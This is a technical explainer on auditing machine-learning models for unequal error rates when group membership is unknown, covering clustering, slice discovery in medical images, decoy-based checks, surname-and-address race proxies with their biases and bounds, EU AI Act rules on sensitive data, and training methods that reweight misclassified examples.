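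The auditor then looks at who is in D and finds mostly people under 30 who have lived at their address for less than a year. That description fits students, recent immigrants and people who have moved for work. The clustering does not show which of these, if any, the model treats badly.

### False alarms

Holstege and colleagues tested the method on artificial data in which the error measure had the same average in all five clusters, so any gap was due to chance. They ran 1,000 simulations with 1,000 records each. They saw substantial gaps when they measured the clusters on the same records used to find them, but the gaps disappeared on records they had set aside.

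Even with records set aside, at least one cluster was significant in far more than 5 percent of simulations when there was no correction for multiple tests. The Bonferroni correction lowered the rate to 5 percent or less, but the method then detected fewer real gaps.

Neither remedy helps if the auditor compares predictions instead of errors. In another simulation, the outcomes were unrelated to the features. A model trained on such data still picks up accidental patterns, so its predictions vary with the features and differ between clusters of similar people. The usual test frequently flagged these differences. Holstege and colleagues eliminated these false alarms with a permutation test, which compares each gap with the gaps that appear after shuffling the outcomes. The problem also largely went away when they compared accuracy instead of predictions.

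Whether those alarms were false depends on the question. The clusters did receive different predictions, and a person whom a model flags because of an accidental pattern still faces the consequences. The permutation test shows whether the gap is larger than a model trained on noise would produce, but it does not show that the model treats people equally.

### The Dutch student grant audit

From 2012 to 2023, the Dutch agency for student finance, DUO, used a scoring rule to decide which students to investigate. DUO paid a grant to students living away from their parents and wanted to catch those who claimed it while still living at home. Each student received points for age and for distance from the parents' address, with an adjustment for some older students. DUO then multiplied the total by a factor for the type of education. For example, a 19-year-old living between 5 and 10 kilometres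 from home received 65 points, which became 78 at the lowest level of vocational education, where the factor was 1.2, and 52 at university, where it was 0.8. DUO treated a score of 60 or more as high risk, so it flagged the vocational student but not the university student.

The rule scored more than 350,000 students. In 2024 the education minister apologised for indirect discrimination against students with a non-European migration background, meaning those born outside Europe or with a parent who was. The government announced 61 million euros in compensation.

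Holstege and colleagues applied bias-aware clustering to 214,599 students from 2014, leaving out those for whom the rule gave no score. The features were education, age and distance. The method found three clusters:

| Cluster | Students | Flagged as high risk | Estimated non-European migration background | Who is in it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56,354 | 3% | 10% | university students, mostly living far from their parents |
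| 2 | 123,203 | 19% | 17% | many students in higher professional education |
| 3 | 35,042 | 50% | 41% | more vocational students, more people aged 15–18 or 25–50, mostly living near their parents |

The flagging rates were almost the same among the 42,920 students set aside for testing. Cluster 2's rate was only two percentage points below everyone else's, but even that was statistically significant, as almost any difference is with so many students. Data from 2019 gave two clusters. In one, 17 percent of students were flagged and an estimated 14 percent had a non-European migration background. In the other, the figures were 46 and 36 percent.

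These are flagging rates, not error rates. DUO knew whether the grant was justified only for the 3,179 students it had investigated, so the audit can't show that the rule was wrong more often about students in cluster 3. Error rates among the 3,179 would not settle this either, because DUO mostly investigated students with high scores.

Flagging rates are still relevant to the legal question. Under EU law, a neutral-looking practice that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is indirect discrimination unless it is an appropriate and necessary way to pursue a legitimate aim. A student whom DUO suspects without good reason is worse off even if the investigation clears them.

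### How much of the result was built in

The clustering used the same three features as the rule. These features have 160 possible combinations, and all students with the same combination end up in the same cluster. They also have the same risk score, apart from the adjustment for some older students. The clusters, which group similar combinations, were therefore almost certain to have different flagging rates. The method largely reproduced the rule, which an auditor could have read in DUO's table of points.

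The clustering didn't use migration background, so the link with it was not built in. But the evidence for the link came from Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, which supplied the number of students with a migration background for each combination. An auditor who has those figures can compare them with the risk scores directly. Without them, the clustering would have produced only a description of vocational students living near their parents, and somebody would have had to suspect that many of them had a migration background. Holstege and colleagues present the method as a starting point for human experts, and the result supports only that use.

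The gap in flagging rates between clusters is also much larger than the gap between the groups. Clusters 1 and 3 differ by 47 percentage points. If background made no difference to flagging within a cluster, the figures in the table would mean that DUO flagged about 28 percent of students with a non-European migration background and 18 percent of the others, a gap of ten points. The true gap could be larger or smaller, because background may well affect flagging within clusters too.

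The three features did not all affect the disparity in the same direction. The rule gave younger students more points, but students aged 23 and over were more likely to have a migration background, so the disparity probably came mainly from education and distance. Clustering could have added more to this audit if it had used features that the rule ignored, such as neighbourhood, because the clusters would not then have been guaranteed to differ.

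### Finding slices of images

Images have no columns, such as age or education, to cluster on, so researchers first pass each image through a neural network that converts it into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Similar images get similar embeddings. The researchers then look for clusters in which the model under audit makes many errors, a method called slice discovery.

One way to test such a method is to plant a slice in a dataset and see whether the method finds it. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) compared four methods on planted slices of three types. Each method's score was the percentage of planted-slice images among the ten it placed most firmly in its slice. A widely used method called Domino scored between 36 and 53 percent. The paper's own method, which looks for images that have high error and are close neighbours, did best,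 with scores between 47 and 61 percent. Four or five of its top ten images therefore typically came from outside the planted slice.

The auditor also has to work out what the images in a slice have in common. Some methods generate a description automatically, but *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) cites meaningless results such as "a photo of setup by banana". In the paper's own method, a language model first proposes attributes, such as lighting or background, and tags every image with them. The program then lists combinations of tags with high error rates, so every slice comes with a description. But it considers any combination shared by at least ten images, and chance can easily produce a large gap in a slice of ten.

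A sensible description can also be wrong about the cause of the errors. Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) warn in *CB-SLICE* that a separate model that writes the description has no access to how the audited model reached its predictions. It may pick out something the images share that has nothing to do with the errors.

### Fifteen groups of chest X-rays

Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, applied slice discovery to a model that detects an enlarged heart. They used a collection of 223,228 chest X-rays with unusually detailed records about the patients and images. Their version of Domino combines embeddings from CLIP, a network trained on ordinary images and their captions, with the predictions of the model under audit. It chooses slices that make the observed data as probable as possible, where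 each slice contributes

P(slice) × P(embedding | slice) × P(prediction | slice)^γ

A larger γ gives the predictions more influence. The slices were defined on one set of images, and the model's performance was measured on a separate set of 22,281.

| | 17 groups defined by recorded information | 15 discovered groups |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate of enlarged heart | 10–24% | 8–61% |
| Accuracy | 0.80–0.94 | 0.61–0.92 |
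| True positive rate | 0.39–0.60 | 0.10–0.98 |

The discovered groups differ much more in accuracy than the recorded groups do, but they also differ more in their base rates, which affect accuracy. Bissoto and colleagues argue that base rates can't be the whole explanation because the groups' true positive rates differ too.

However, some of this variation is inevitable because the model's predictions helped to define the groups. In the group with the lowest accuracy, the model classified nearly every heart as enlarged, so its true positive rate was 98 percent and its specificity 2 percent. Any group of flagged images will have a similarly high true positive rate and low specificity. The 61 percent accuracy is therefore close to the model's precision on these images, and does not show that the model performs poorly for a particular kind of patient.

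Bissoto and colleagues then checked which recorded attributes were unusually common in each group. The strongest associations were with how the image was taken, including whether it showed the chest from the front or the side and whether the X-ray beam passed from front to back or back to front. The direction matters because a front-to-back beam makes the heart look larger. Medical devices such as tubes and pacemakers were also important. Demographic attributes rarely stood out. Sex had a mild association with five groups, and the only ethnic category with a significant association was Pacific Islander, in one group.

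The clearest exception was a group that included many men with a high body mass index. The model detected only 10 percent of the group's enlarged hearts, though the confidence interval runs from about 0 to 20 percent. Bissoto and colleagues suggest that a specialist should review such patients instead of relying on the model. That is a reasonable precaution, but the low detection rate does not show that the model fails because of sex or weight.

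The records offered no good explanation for several groups. Two groups had similar profiles, dominated by medical devices, yet the model detected 39 percent of enlarged hearts in one and 15 percent in the other. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) also warns that discovered groups can be hard to interpret clinically. An expert may recognise what the images in a group share, but may also see a pattern that isn't there.

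The groups also depend on which network produces the embeddings. When Bissoto and colleagues replaced CLIP with a version trained on medical images and text, the range of accuracy was similar but the groups were different. Four of the 15 were now associated with lung diseases, while none had been before. A group of older patients appeared, and the link with body mass index disappeared. The audited model and the X-rays had not changed, so an auditor should be wary of treating either set as the natural divisions among patients.

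### When a slice looks like a social group

A slice can contain many members of a social group without representing that group well. In *Fairness Beyond Demographics*, for example, Masroor, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) sorted images of skin lesions into seven clusters by appearance. In one cluster, 76 percent of the patients were over 60 and 70 percent were men, and the model's predicted probabilities were much less accurate than in most other clusters. The lower accuracy in this cluster is not enough evidence that the model fails older men.

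But 66 percent of the lesions in that cluster were malignant, while another cluster had no malignant lesions and almost no prediction error. Across the clusters, error generally rose with the share of malignant lesions. The age pattern may therefore exist only because skin cancer is more common in older people. To find out, the auditor would have to compare older and younger patients with the same diagnosis, both inside and outside the cluster.

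Masroor and colleagues found only weak agreement overall between their clusters and sex, age or skin type. This matters for a mathematical result in the same paper, which assumes that every demographic group consists of whole clusters. Under that assumption, no group's average error can exceed that of the worst cluster, because a group's error is a weighted average of the errors in its clusters. An auditor who had checked all the clusters could then calculate an upper limit on every group's error without knowing who belonged to which group.

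The result is correct, but its condition does not hold for these images. Every cluster contained both men and women, and both older and younger patients. When a group makes up only part of each cluster, that part may have a higher error rate than the cluster as a whole. In a cluster of 100 people with an error rate of 10 percent, all ten errors could fall on members of one group.

### Checking a slice with decoys

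A search looks through many possible slices, so some will have high error rates by chance. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, propose a check using decoys, which are fake properties with no connection to the errors. They developed it for language models, where a property might be whether a question is long, but it works equally well for properties of people, such as whether a borrower rents a home. The procedure, called JANUS, has five steps:

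1. Divide the records into a discovery set and a holdout set.
2. For each yes-or-no property, calculate the gap in error rates between discovery records with the property and those without it.
3. Create decoys by shuffling a property's values among the records, leaving the errors where they are. Calculate the gap for each decoy.
4. Choose the smallest gap size at which the estimated share of false findings is at most 10 percent, and select every property whose gap is at least that large.
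5. Report a selected property only if its gap on the holdout set has the same direction and is at least 10 points.

The estimate in step 4 is

(real properties / decoys) × (decoys that pass / real properties that pass)

Suppose an auditor tests 40 properties and creates 200 decoys. At a gap of 15 points, 8 real properties and 10 decoys pass. Since 5 percent of the decoys pass, about 2 of the 40 real properties would be expected to pass by chance, so an estimated 25 percent of the 8 findings are false. At 20 points, 5 real properties and 2 decoys pass, and the estimate falls to 8 percent. If no smaller gap meets the 10 percent limit, the auditor takes those 5 properties to the holdout set.

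Repantis and colleagues first tested JANUS on 160 questions that a language model had to answer by looking up codes in tables. They made some questions harder by requiring more lookups. The model was wrong on 65 percent of those and 7.5 percent of the rest, and JANUS confirmed the pattern. It confirmed no patterns in samples from two public benchmarks. In a separate analysis of one benchmark, 20 of 34 properties had gaps of at least 10 points in the discovery set, but only one stood out from the decoys. Its gap shrank from 36 points to 5 on the holdout set.

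SliceLine, a program that searches for combinations of properties (slices) with high error, found some with error rates of 85 to 93 percent on that benchmark, where the model got about half of all questions wrong. These slices may be real, but Repantis and colleagues did not run their own check on them, and an auditor cannot know without such a check.

JANUS did no better than the standard methods. When the researchers shuffled the errors so that no real patterns remained, JANUS still reported at least one pattern in 8.5 percent of runs with that benchmark's settings. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, followed by the same holdout check, did so in 1.4 percent of runs. Using 1,000 decoys instead of 100 reduced JANUS's rate to about 4 percent. For a fixed list of yes-or-no properties, an auditor can therefore use Benjamini-Hochberg and a holdout set without decoys.

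The check also misses most gaps of moderate size when the sample is small. In simulations with 115 to 160 records, JANUS confirmed a true gap of 15 points less than 10 percent of the time. The gap had to reach 36 to 47 points before JANUS confirmed it in about 80 percent of runs. If an audit of this size confirms no gaps, that is very weak evidence that the model treats everyone equally.

### Groups that a search misses

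More data will not help if the recorded features don't distinguish the group. Suppose a model makes errors on 40 percent of the 100 people in group K and 10 percent of the 900 people outside it. A search divides everyone into five clusters of 200, with K's members spread evenly among them. Each cluster then has 20 people from K, with 8 errors, and 180 others, with 18 errors. The error rate is 13 percent in every cluster, so the search finds no difference, although the gap between K and everyone else is 30 percentage points.

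Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *Mining the Minoria*, found that ordinary clusters often have much the same mix of groups as the whole dataset. They instead look for unusual combinations of features. They score each person by a weighted sum of their features, choosing the weights so that a small number of people score far from the rest. They then examine the model's errors among those people.

They tried this on 400 applications to US universities, with about 1.1 women for every man. Among the 40 applicants at the far end of the line, there were two women for every man, and the model's accuracy was 61 percent instead of 70. This is weak evidence, because the 40 included about 27 women where 21 would be expected, and men outnumbered women among the furthest 80 applicants.

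Dehghankar and Asudeh tested the search on 20,000 artificial records they created from two groups, one much smaller than the other. The search found the smaller group when a weighted sum of the features could tell the groups apart with more than 80 percent accuracy. When the groups overlapped heavily, its three best results mixed them together.

With images, the network that produces the embeddings may discard the relevant information, because developers train networks to ignore variation that doesn't matter for their task, such as small differences in how a scanner was set up. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that clustering such a network's embeddings may miss failures caused by those differences. Using a network trained for another purpose, as Bissoto and colleagues did with CLIP, may recover some of this information,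 but that network also misses some differences.

In their chest X-ray audit, the search did not reveal a gap that appeared when they divided patients by race. The model caught 60 percent of enlarged hearts in Black patients, compared with 47 percent in all patients, and its specificity was 89 percent in Black patients, compared with 94 percent in all patients. Black patients thus had fewer misses and more false alarms, the pattern that appears when a model gives a group higher scores. None of the 15 discovered groups had a significant association with being Black, so an auditor who looked only at those groups would not have noticed the difference. Bissoto and colleagues recommend using slice discovery alongside the usual comparison of named groups. That comparison is possible only when the auditor knows, or can estimate, who belongs to each group.

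## Guessing who belongs to a group, from proxies or from the errors themselves

US law forbids car lenders to discriminate by race, but it generally bars them from asking applicants their race. An auditor who wants to compare a lending model's error rates by race therefore has to guess each applicant's race. The auditor can guess from proxies such as surname and address, or from the errors themselves, assuming that the people the model gets wrong mostly belong to the group it serves badly.

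### Guessing race from surname and address

The usual American method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), starts from the racial make-up of everyone with a given surname and adjusts it for where the person lives:

P(group | surname, place) = P(group | surname) × P(place | group) / (the same product, summed over all groups)

Suppose half of the people with a certain surname are Black and half are white. A person with that surname lives in a district that has 10 of every 100,000 Black residents of the country and 2 of every 100,000 white residents. The probability that this person is Black is (0.5 × 10)/(0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2), or 83 percent. The calculation assumes that surname and place are unrelated within a racial group, which is doubtful because relatives who share a surname often live near each other.

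US regulators used BISG in a 2013 case against the car lender Ally Bank, which led to a $98 million fine. Critics objected that the method tended to overstate racial gaps. In *Fairness Under Unawareness*, Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018) tried to explain why, and compared two ways of using BISG's probabilities.

The common way is to assign each person to the likeliest group and treat the guess as fact. An auditor can also set a minimum probability, such as 80 percent, and leave out everyone below it. The alternative is to count each person towards every group, in proportion to the probability of belonging to it. For a model's error rate in group K, the two estimates are

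assigned estimate = errors among people assigned to K / people assigned to K

weighted estimate = Σ pᵢeᵢ / Σ pᵢ

where pᵢ is person i's probability of belonging to K, and eᵢ is 1 if the model was wrong about that person and 0 otherwise. Five people with a 20 percent probability each thus count as one member of K.

To estimate the share of ill people the model misses, the auditor includes only ill people in the sums, so the probabilities of belonging to K must also be those for ill people. If an illness is twice as common in K as elsewhere, and 20 percent of a district's residents belong to K, then about 33 percent of its ill residents will belong to K.

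Weighting errors by the probability of group membership usually works better for small groups than assigning each person to their likeliest group. *Learning With Multi-Group Guarantees For Clusterable Subpopulations* (Dai, Haghtalab and Zhao, 2024) finds that weighting gives stronger guarantees for these groups. If nobody has more than a 40 percent probability of belonging to a group, and another group is always likelier, assignment leaves that group with no members. Weighting also helps protect privacy. The estimate is a linear function of the test results, so a company can calculate it on encrypted data, as *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024) describes for LinkedIn.

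### When the estimates are wrong

Suppose two districts, North and South, have 1,000 residents each. North has 800 members of group J and 200 of group K, and South has 200 of J and 800 of K. The auditor knows only where people live, and so gives everyone in North a 20 percent probability of belonging to K and everyone in South an 80 percent probability. Assigning each person to the more probable group puts all of North in J and all of South in K. The table shows three ways a model's errors might be distributed.

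| | Errors depend on district | Errors depend on group | Errors depend on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| J in North | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| K in North | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| J in South | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| K in South | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| True gap (K minus J) | 12 points | 20 points | 16 points |
| Assigned estimate | 20 points | 12 points | 16 points |
| Weighted estimate | 12 points | 7.2 points | 9.6 points |

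When errors depend only on the district, assignment exaggerates the gap because it counts K's members in North, who have few errors, as members of J. Weighting gives the correct gap because people in the same district have the same error rate whichever group they belong to.

When errors depend only on the group, both estimates are too small. Each district's error rate mixes the two groups, and weighting then mixes the districts as well. When errors depend on both group and district, assignment happens to be exactly right, because the 200 people it wrongly moves into each group have the same error rate. It would not be exactly right in a slightly different population.

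The weighted estimate is therefore biased if error and true membership remain correlated among people with the same proxy. The size of the bias is

weighted gap = true gap − average covariance of error and membership at the same p / variance of membership

In the middle column, K's error rate is 20 points higher than J's within each district. The covariance is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.20 = 0.032 and the variance of membership is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so weighting understates the gap by 0.032 / 0.25 = 0.128, or 12.8 points. If K's members had fewer errors than their neighbours in J, weighting would overstate the gap.

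Chen and colleagues point out that this bias disappears if the outcome is a model's decision and the proxy includes all of the model's inputs, since people with the same inputs get the same decision. The bias can remain when the outcome is an error, because whether a decision is an error also depends on what is true of the person, which can differ between groups with the same inputs.

An auditor can't detect the bias from the proxy data alone. In the middle column, the auditor sees error rates of 14 percent in North and 26 percent in South. Those rates would be the same if errors depended only on the district, in which case the true gap would be 7.2 points instead of 20. Without an assumption about how each district's errors are split between J and K, the gap could be anything from 28 points in K's favour to 40 points against it. To narrow this range, the auditor needs to learn the true group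 of at least some people and compare J and K within the same district.

### Proxy estimates checked against recorded race

Mortgage lenders, unlike car lenders, have to record applicants' race, so researchers can test the proxies on mortgage data. Chen and colleagues used about 17 million US applications from 2011 and 2012, with the census tract as the only proxy. Assignment overstated the gaps in approval rates between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, while weighting understated them. The study measured gaps in decisions, but the same formulas apply to gaps in errors.

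The errors in assignment roughly followed the pattern in the left column of the table. Black applicants in mostly Black tracts had lower approval rates than Black applicants elsewhere, and the applicants assignment counted as Black were mainly from those tracts. Raising the minimum probability from 50 to 90 percent made the overstatement worse and increased the share of applicants left out from 6.5 to 63 percent. A higher minimum makes each guess more reliable, but the people who remain are less typical of their group.

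Neither estimate errs in the same direction on all data. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, compared guessed and self-reported race for 1.85 million voters in North Carolina. They used first names as well as surnames and addresses, and assigned each voter to the most likely group. Of the voters assigned to the Black group, 74 percent were Black. But the method correctly identified only 65 percent of Black voters and classified 32 percent of them as white. It correctly identified only 13 percent of voters outside the four main groups.

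The researchers then gave each voter the average car insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age and sex in the same postal area. These are the differences from white voters in dollars a month:

| | Self-reported race | Effect of mixing groups alone | Guessed race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 2.04 | 1.68 | 1.77 |
| Black | 2.66 | 1.71 | 3.42 |
| Hispanic | 3.55 | 2.52 | 3.32 |

For the middle column, Xin and colleagues replaced each voter's premium with the average for their self-reported group and sorted the voters by guessed race. This isolates the effect of putting people in the wrong group, and that effect shrinks every gap. With actual premiums, guessed race made the gap for Black voters larger than the true one. Premiums in this dataset vary only by area, age and sex, and the method is more likely to recognise Black voters who live in heavily Black areas, where premiums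 tend to be higher. When the researchers controlled for age, sex, and the area's income, poverty and unemployment, the gap was still $2.27 using guessed race, compared with $1.74 using self-reported race.

Weighting can also fail badly. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) reports that, in the same state, a common BISG estimator put the gap between Black and white voters in Democratic registration at 24.1 percentage points, when the true gap was 54.6 points. Black and white neighbours with the same surname often belong to different parties, and the proxy can't capture that difference.

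### Putting bounds on the gap

The auditor can instead use regression, fitting a straight line to each person's error against their probability of belonging to K. The slope is the estimated gap in error between someone who certainly belongs to K and someone who certainly doesn't. The estimate is correct if, within each true group, error is uncorrelated with the probability. In the three columns of the district example, the slopes are 33.3, 20 and 26.7 points, so this estimate is right when errors depend only on the group.

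Elzayn, Black and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features*, proved that the weighted estimate and the slope can serve as bounds. The true gap lies between them if two correlations have the same sign:

1. between error and true membership, among people with the same probability;
2. between error and the probability, among people in the same true group.

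For example, when errors depend on both district and group, both correlations are positive, and the true gap of 16 points lies between 9.6 and 26.7. The auditor checks the signs of the correlations on a small sample of people whose group is known.

The researchers tested this on models that predicted who would vote in the 2016 election in six US states. In each test they used 150,000 voters and revealed the race of only 1,500. With an allowance for sampling error, the bounds contained the true gaps in false positive rate and true positive rate. They were on average 3.8 times narrower than the bounds from an earlier method by Kallus and colleagues, which makes no assumption about the two correlations. The earlier bounds ran from about −50 to +50 percentage points, so they did not show which group was worse off.

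An auditor who knows the race of 1,500 people could also compare error rates among them without a proxy. But if 300 of them are Black and 150 of those voted, an estimated true positive rate of 80 percent for Black voters has a margin of error of about 6 points. The proxy lets the auditor use the other 148,500 records, although the check on the two correlations still depends on the small sample and can be wrong.

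*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) applied the same bounds to audits by the US Internal Revenue Service, which does not record taxpayers' race. The study covered 148 million tax returns for 2014, of which the agency had audited about 780,000. By the weighted estimate, it audited 1.24 percent of Black taxpayers and 0.43 percent of everyone else, a gap of 0.81 percentage points. The regression estimate of the gap was 1.34 points. If both are valid bounds, the agency audited Black taxpayers at between 2.9 and 4.7 times the rate of others.

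To check the assumption, the researchers matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina voter records, which include self-reported race. Both correlations were positive overall and among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-income workers. Records from six other states gave similar results. Among people who did not claim the credit, however, the true gap in the North Carolina data was slightly larger than the supposed upper bound. The method is therefore less reliable for some subgroups than for the whole population.

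A group's higher audit rate could reflect more unpaid tax, so a gap in audit rates is not necessarily a gap in error rates. Elzayn and colleagues used the agency's random audits to compare people who underreported similar amounts. Among those who claimed the credit, Black taxpayers still had higher audit rates at every level of underreporting. Simulations suggest that much of the gap came from the choice of target, as in the health program that predicted costs instead of illness. The agency looked mainly for wrongly claimed credits. If it had looked for the largest total of unpaid tax, it would have audited Black claimants at a lower rate than others.

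### What EU law allows

The EU's AI Act originally let providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnicity and health, to detect and correct bias. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*, widened this permission. The rule is now in Article 4a, which Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* summarises. Providers of high-risk systems may use sensitive data only when "strictly necessary", and only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. They must limit re-use, keep the data secure and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

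Article 4a also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, and providers and users of other AI systems. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, a summary written before final adoption, it covers them only if the bias is likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination.

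To meet the requirement that other data would not do, an auditor can reasonably argue from the North Carolina evidence that a surname proxy is not good enough. Without knowing some people's true group, nobody can tell how far off the estimate is. A guess at someone's ethnicity may also count as sensitive data, so using a proxy does not necessarily avoid the restrictions.

The article permits organisations to use such data, but they still have to obtain it, and people may decline to give their ethnicity. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendment also postponed the obligations for many high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028. For those systems, organisations have wider permission to examine sensitive data before they have a duty to look for bias.

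### Treating the misclassified people as the group

If there is no usable proxy, a developer may take the misclassified people as a stand-in for the disadvantaged group. How good a stand-in they are follows from Bayes' rule. If a minority makes up a share m of the population, and the model's error rate is a in the minority and b in the majority, then

P(minority | error) = m × a / (m × a + (1 − m) × b)

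Suppose 500 of 10,000 people belong to the minority, and the model is wrong about 60 percent of them and 5 percent of the majority. It makes 300 errors on the minority and 475 on the majority, so the minority accounts for 39 percent of all errors, almost eight times its share of the population. But if we use the people the model gets wrong as a stand-in for the minority, 61 percent of them still belong to the majority, even though the model's error rate is 12 times as high for the minority.

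Wrong labels make the stand-in much worse. If a clerk flips 10 percent of the labels at random and the model's predictions stay the same, a flipped label turns a correct prediction into an apparent error and an error into an apparently correct prediction. An error rate of e becomes

0.9 × e + 0.1 × (1 − e)

The majority's measured error rate rises from 5 to 14 percent, while the minority's falls slightly, from 60 to 58 percent. The majority now has 1,330 apparent errors and the minority has 290, so the minority's share of apparent errors drops from 39 to 18 percent. Random noise affects the majority more because the model was right about nearly all of its members, so more correct predictions can be counted as errors.

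### Training methods that use the errors

Several training methods use errors in this way to improve a model for groups that nobody has labelled. Researchers often test these methods on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. A model can get most of the images right by looking at the background, but this shortcut fails on the minority that show waterbirds on land or landbirds on water.

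Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, formally state the underlying assumption that, after the first round of training, the model's predictions follow the shortcut except in a small share ε of cases. The model's error rate is then ε in the majority and 1 − ε in the minority. If the minority is 5 percent of the data and ε is 2 percent, the minority accounts for 72 percent of the errors by Bayes' rule. That share falls to 50 percent when ε is 5 percent, and to 17 percent when ε is 20 percent.

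Just Train Twice trains a model briefly, collects the training examples it gets wrong, and then trains a second model with extra weight on those examples. The first run is short because a large network eventually memorises almost all of its training data, leaving few errors to collect. Developers usually choose when to stop by checking performance on a smaller dataset with known groups, so the method usually still needs some group labels.

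Environment inference takes a trained model and looks for the way of splitting the data in two that makes the relation between the model's predictions and the labels differ most from one part to the other. In Waterbirds, an ideal split would put birds on their usual background in one part and the rest in the other. The developer then trains a new model to work in both parts, which discourages it from relying on the background.

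Adversarial reweighting, proposed by Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, uses two models that train in turn. One, the learner, makes the predictions. The other, the adversary, sees each person's features and label and gives more weight to the kinds of people on whom the learner does badly. Person i's weight is

1 + n × f(xᵢ, yᵢ) / Σ f(xⱼ, yⱼ)

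where n is the number of people and f is the adversary's output, between 0 and 1. The learner then adjusts to reduce its weighted error. Nobody's weight falls below 1, so the learner can't ignore anyone.

The adversary is deliberately simple so that it can only pick out regions, such as people with low incomes who nevertheless repaid, and not individual mislabelled records, as a complex one could. Lahoti and colleagues found that the simplest version, a linear model, worked best on their datasets of incomes, law school admissions and reoffending. On all three, the learner became better at ranking positive cases above negative ones in the worst-served group.

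Just Train Twice and environment inference both assume that the model first learns a shortcut that works for the majority and fails for the minority. Adversarial reweighting can also find errors with other causes, if those errors are concentrated among people with similar features and labels. None of these methods helps a minority whose errors are no more frequent than everyone else's.

Luo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness without Demographics through Learning Graph of Gradients*, try to reduce the effect of mislabelled records. They describe each person by the network's internal features multiplied by the size of the error, link people with similar results, and share the weights among neighbours, so that an isolated bad label gains less weight. They argue that the product contains more information about group membership than the features do, but they assume in their proof that both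 the features and the error can be recovered from the product. When the error is close to zero, the product is too, whatever the features, so it contains little information about people whom the model confidently gets right.

### Results from 2026

Garg and colleagues train the model itself to divide examples by its errors. After each round of training, examples the model got right go to an "easy" branch and the others to a "hard" branch, and the model learns to predict the branch along with the class. In Waterbirds, 82 percent of the landbirds on water ended up in hard branches. In a set of celebrity photographs where most blond people are women, 73 percent of the blond men did too. But in photographs of skin lesions, where many benign images contain coloured patches, hard branches received only 47 percent of the minority group, benign lesions without patches.

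These figures show how many minority examples the method found, but not how many majority examples were in the same branches, so a branch that contained every example would score 100 percent.

Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, uses sensitivity to small changes instead of errors. The method starts with a fully trained model, blurs every training image and flags those for which the predicted class changes. It requires no group labels and no decision about when to stop training. On Waterbirds it gave these results:

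| | Images | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 7.3% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 70.7% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 69.6% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 3.5% |

The method found 70 percent of the minority images, but only 37 percent of the images it flagged belonged to the minority. The second figure is low because the minority makes up only 5 percent of the images, so wrongly flagging about 6 percent of the majority produces 293 wrong flags, compared with 169 right ones.

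Kumar then retrained the model so that, within each class, flagged and unflagged images had equal influence. Accuracy for the group with the lowest accuracy rose from 57.3 to 80.8 percent. Retraining with the true groups instead of the flags raised it to 85.8 percent. The wrong flags did little damage because they only gave extra weight to some majority images. These results show that the signal can work, but one dataset and a single training run are too few to tell how often it does.

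Kumar explains the signal by memorisation, arguing that the model classifies majority images by a general rule and memorises the exceptions, which makes its predictions on the exceptions fragile. Another possible explanation is that blurring removes the fine detail of the bird but leaves the colour of the background, so a model that can no longer detect the bird may rely on the background instead. This would change the prediction mainly for birds on the unusual background. If so, the method may fail when the shortcut is itself a fine detail, such as small print in the corner of an X-ray, because blurring would remove the shortcut too. Testing several kinds of distortion would help to show which explanation is right.

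### When errors do not reveal the group

A stand-in group made up of mostly the wrong people can still work for retraining, but not for an audit. If an auditor defines a group as the people the model misclassified, its error rate is 100 percent by definition, so comparing it with everyone else's is no evidence of unequal treatment. The auditor also can't tell from the errors alone whether they come from a disadvantaged group, wrong labels or cases that are hard for everyone.

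Wrong labels are the easiest of these to check for. The auditor can have experts relabel a random sample of the apparent errors without seeing the model's predictions. If the experts often agree with the model, the stand-in group consists largely of people whose labels were wrong. Lahoti and colleagues report that adversarial reweighting also works less well when labels are noisy.

A minority that is easy to predict is harder to notice, because it barely appears among the errors. Suppose only 10 of the 500 minority members have an illness, and the model calls all 500 healthy. The model has missed every ill person in the minority, but its error rate for the group is 2 percent, lower than the majority's 5 percent, and the group accounts for only 10 of 485 errors. Looking at ill people separately helps, but if the model also misses 380 ill people in the majority, the minority makes up less than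 3 percent of the misses.

The direction of a gap can also hinder the method. In Bissoto and colleagues' audit of a model that detects enlarged hearts, the model missed a smaller share of cases in Black patients than in patients overall, but gave them more false alarms. A developer who collected the missed cases would have found Black patients underrepresented among them.

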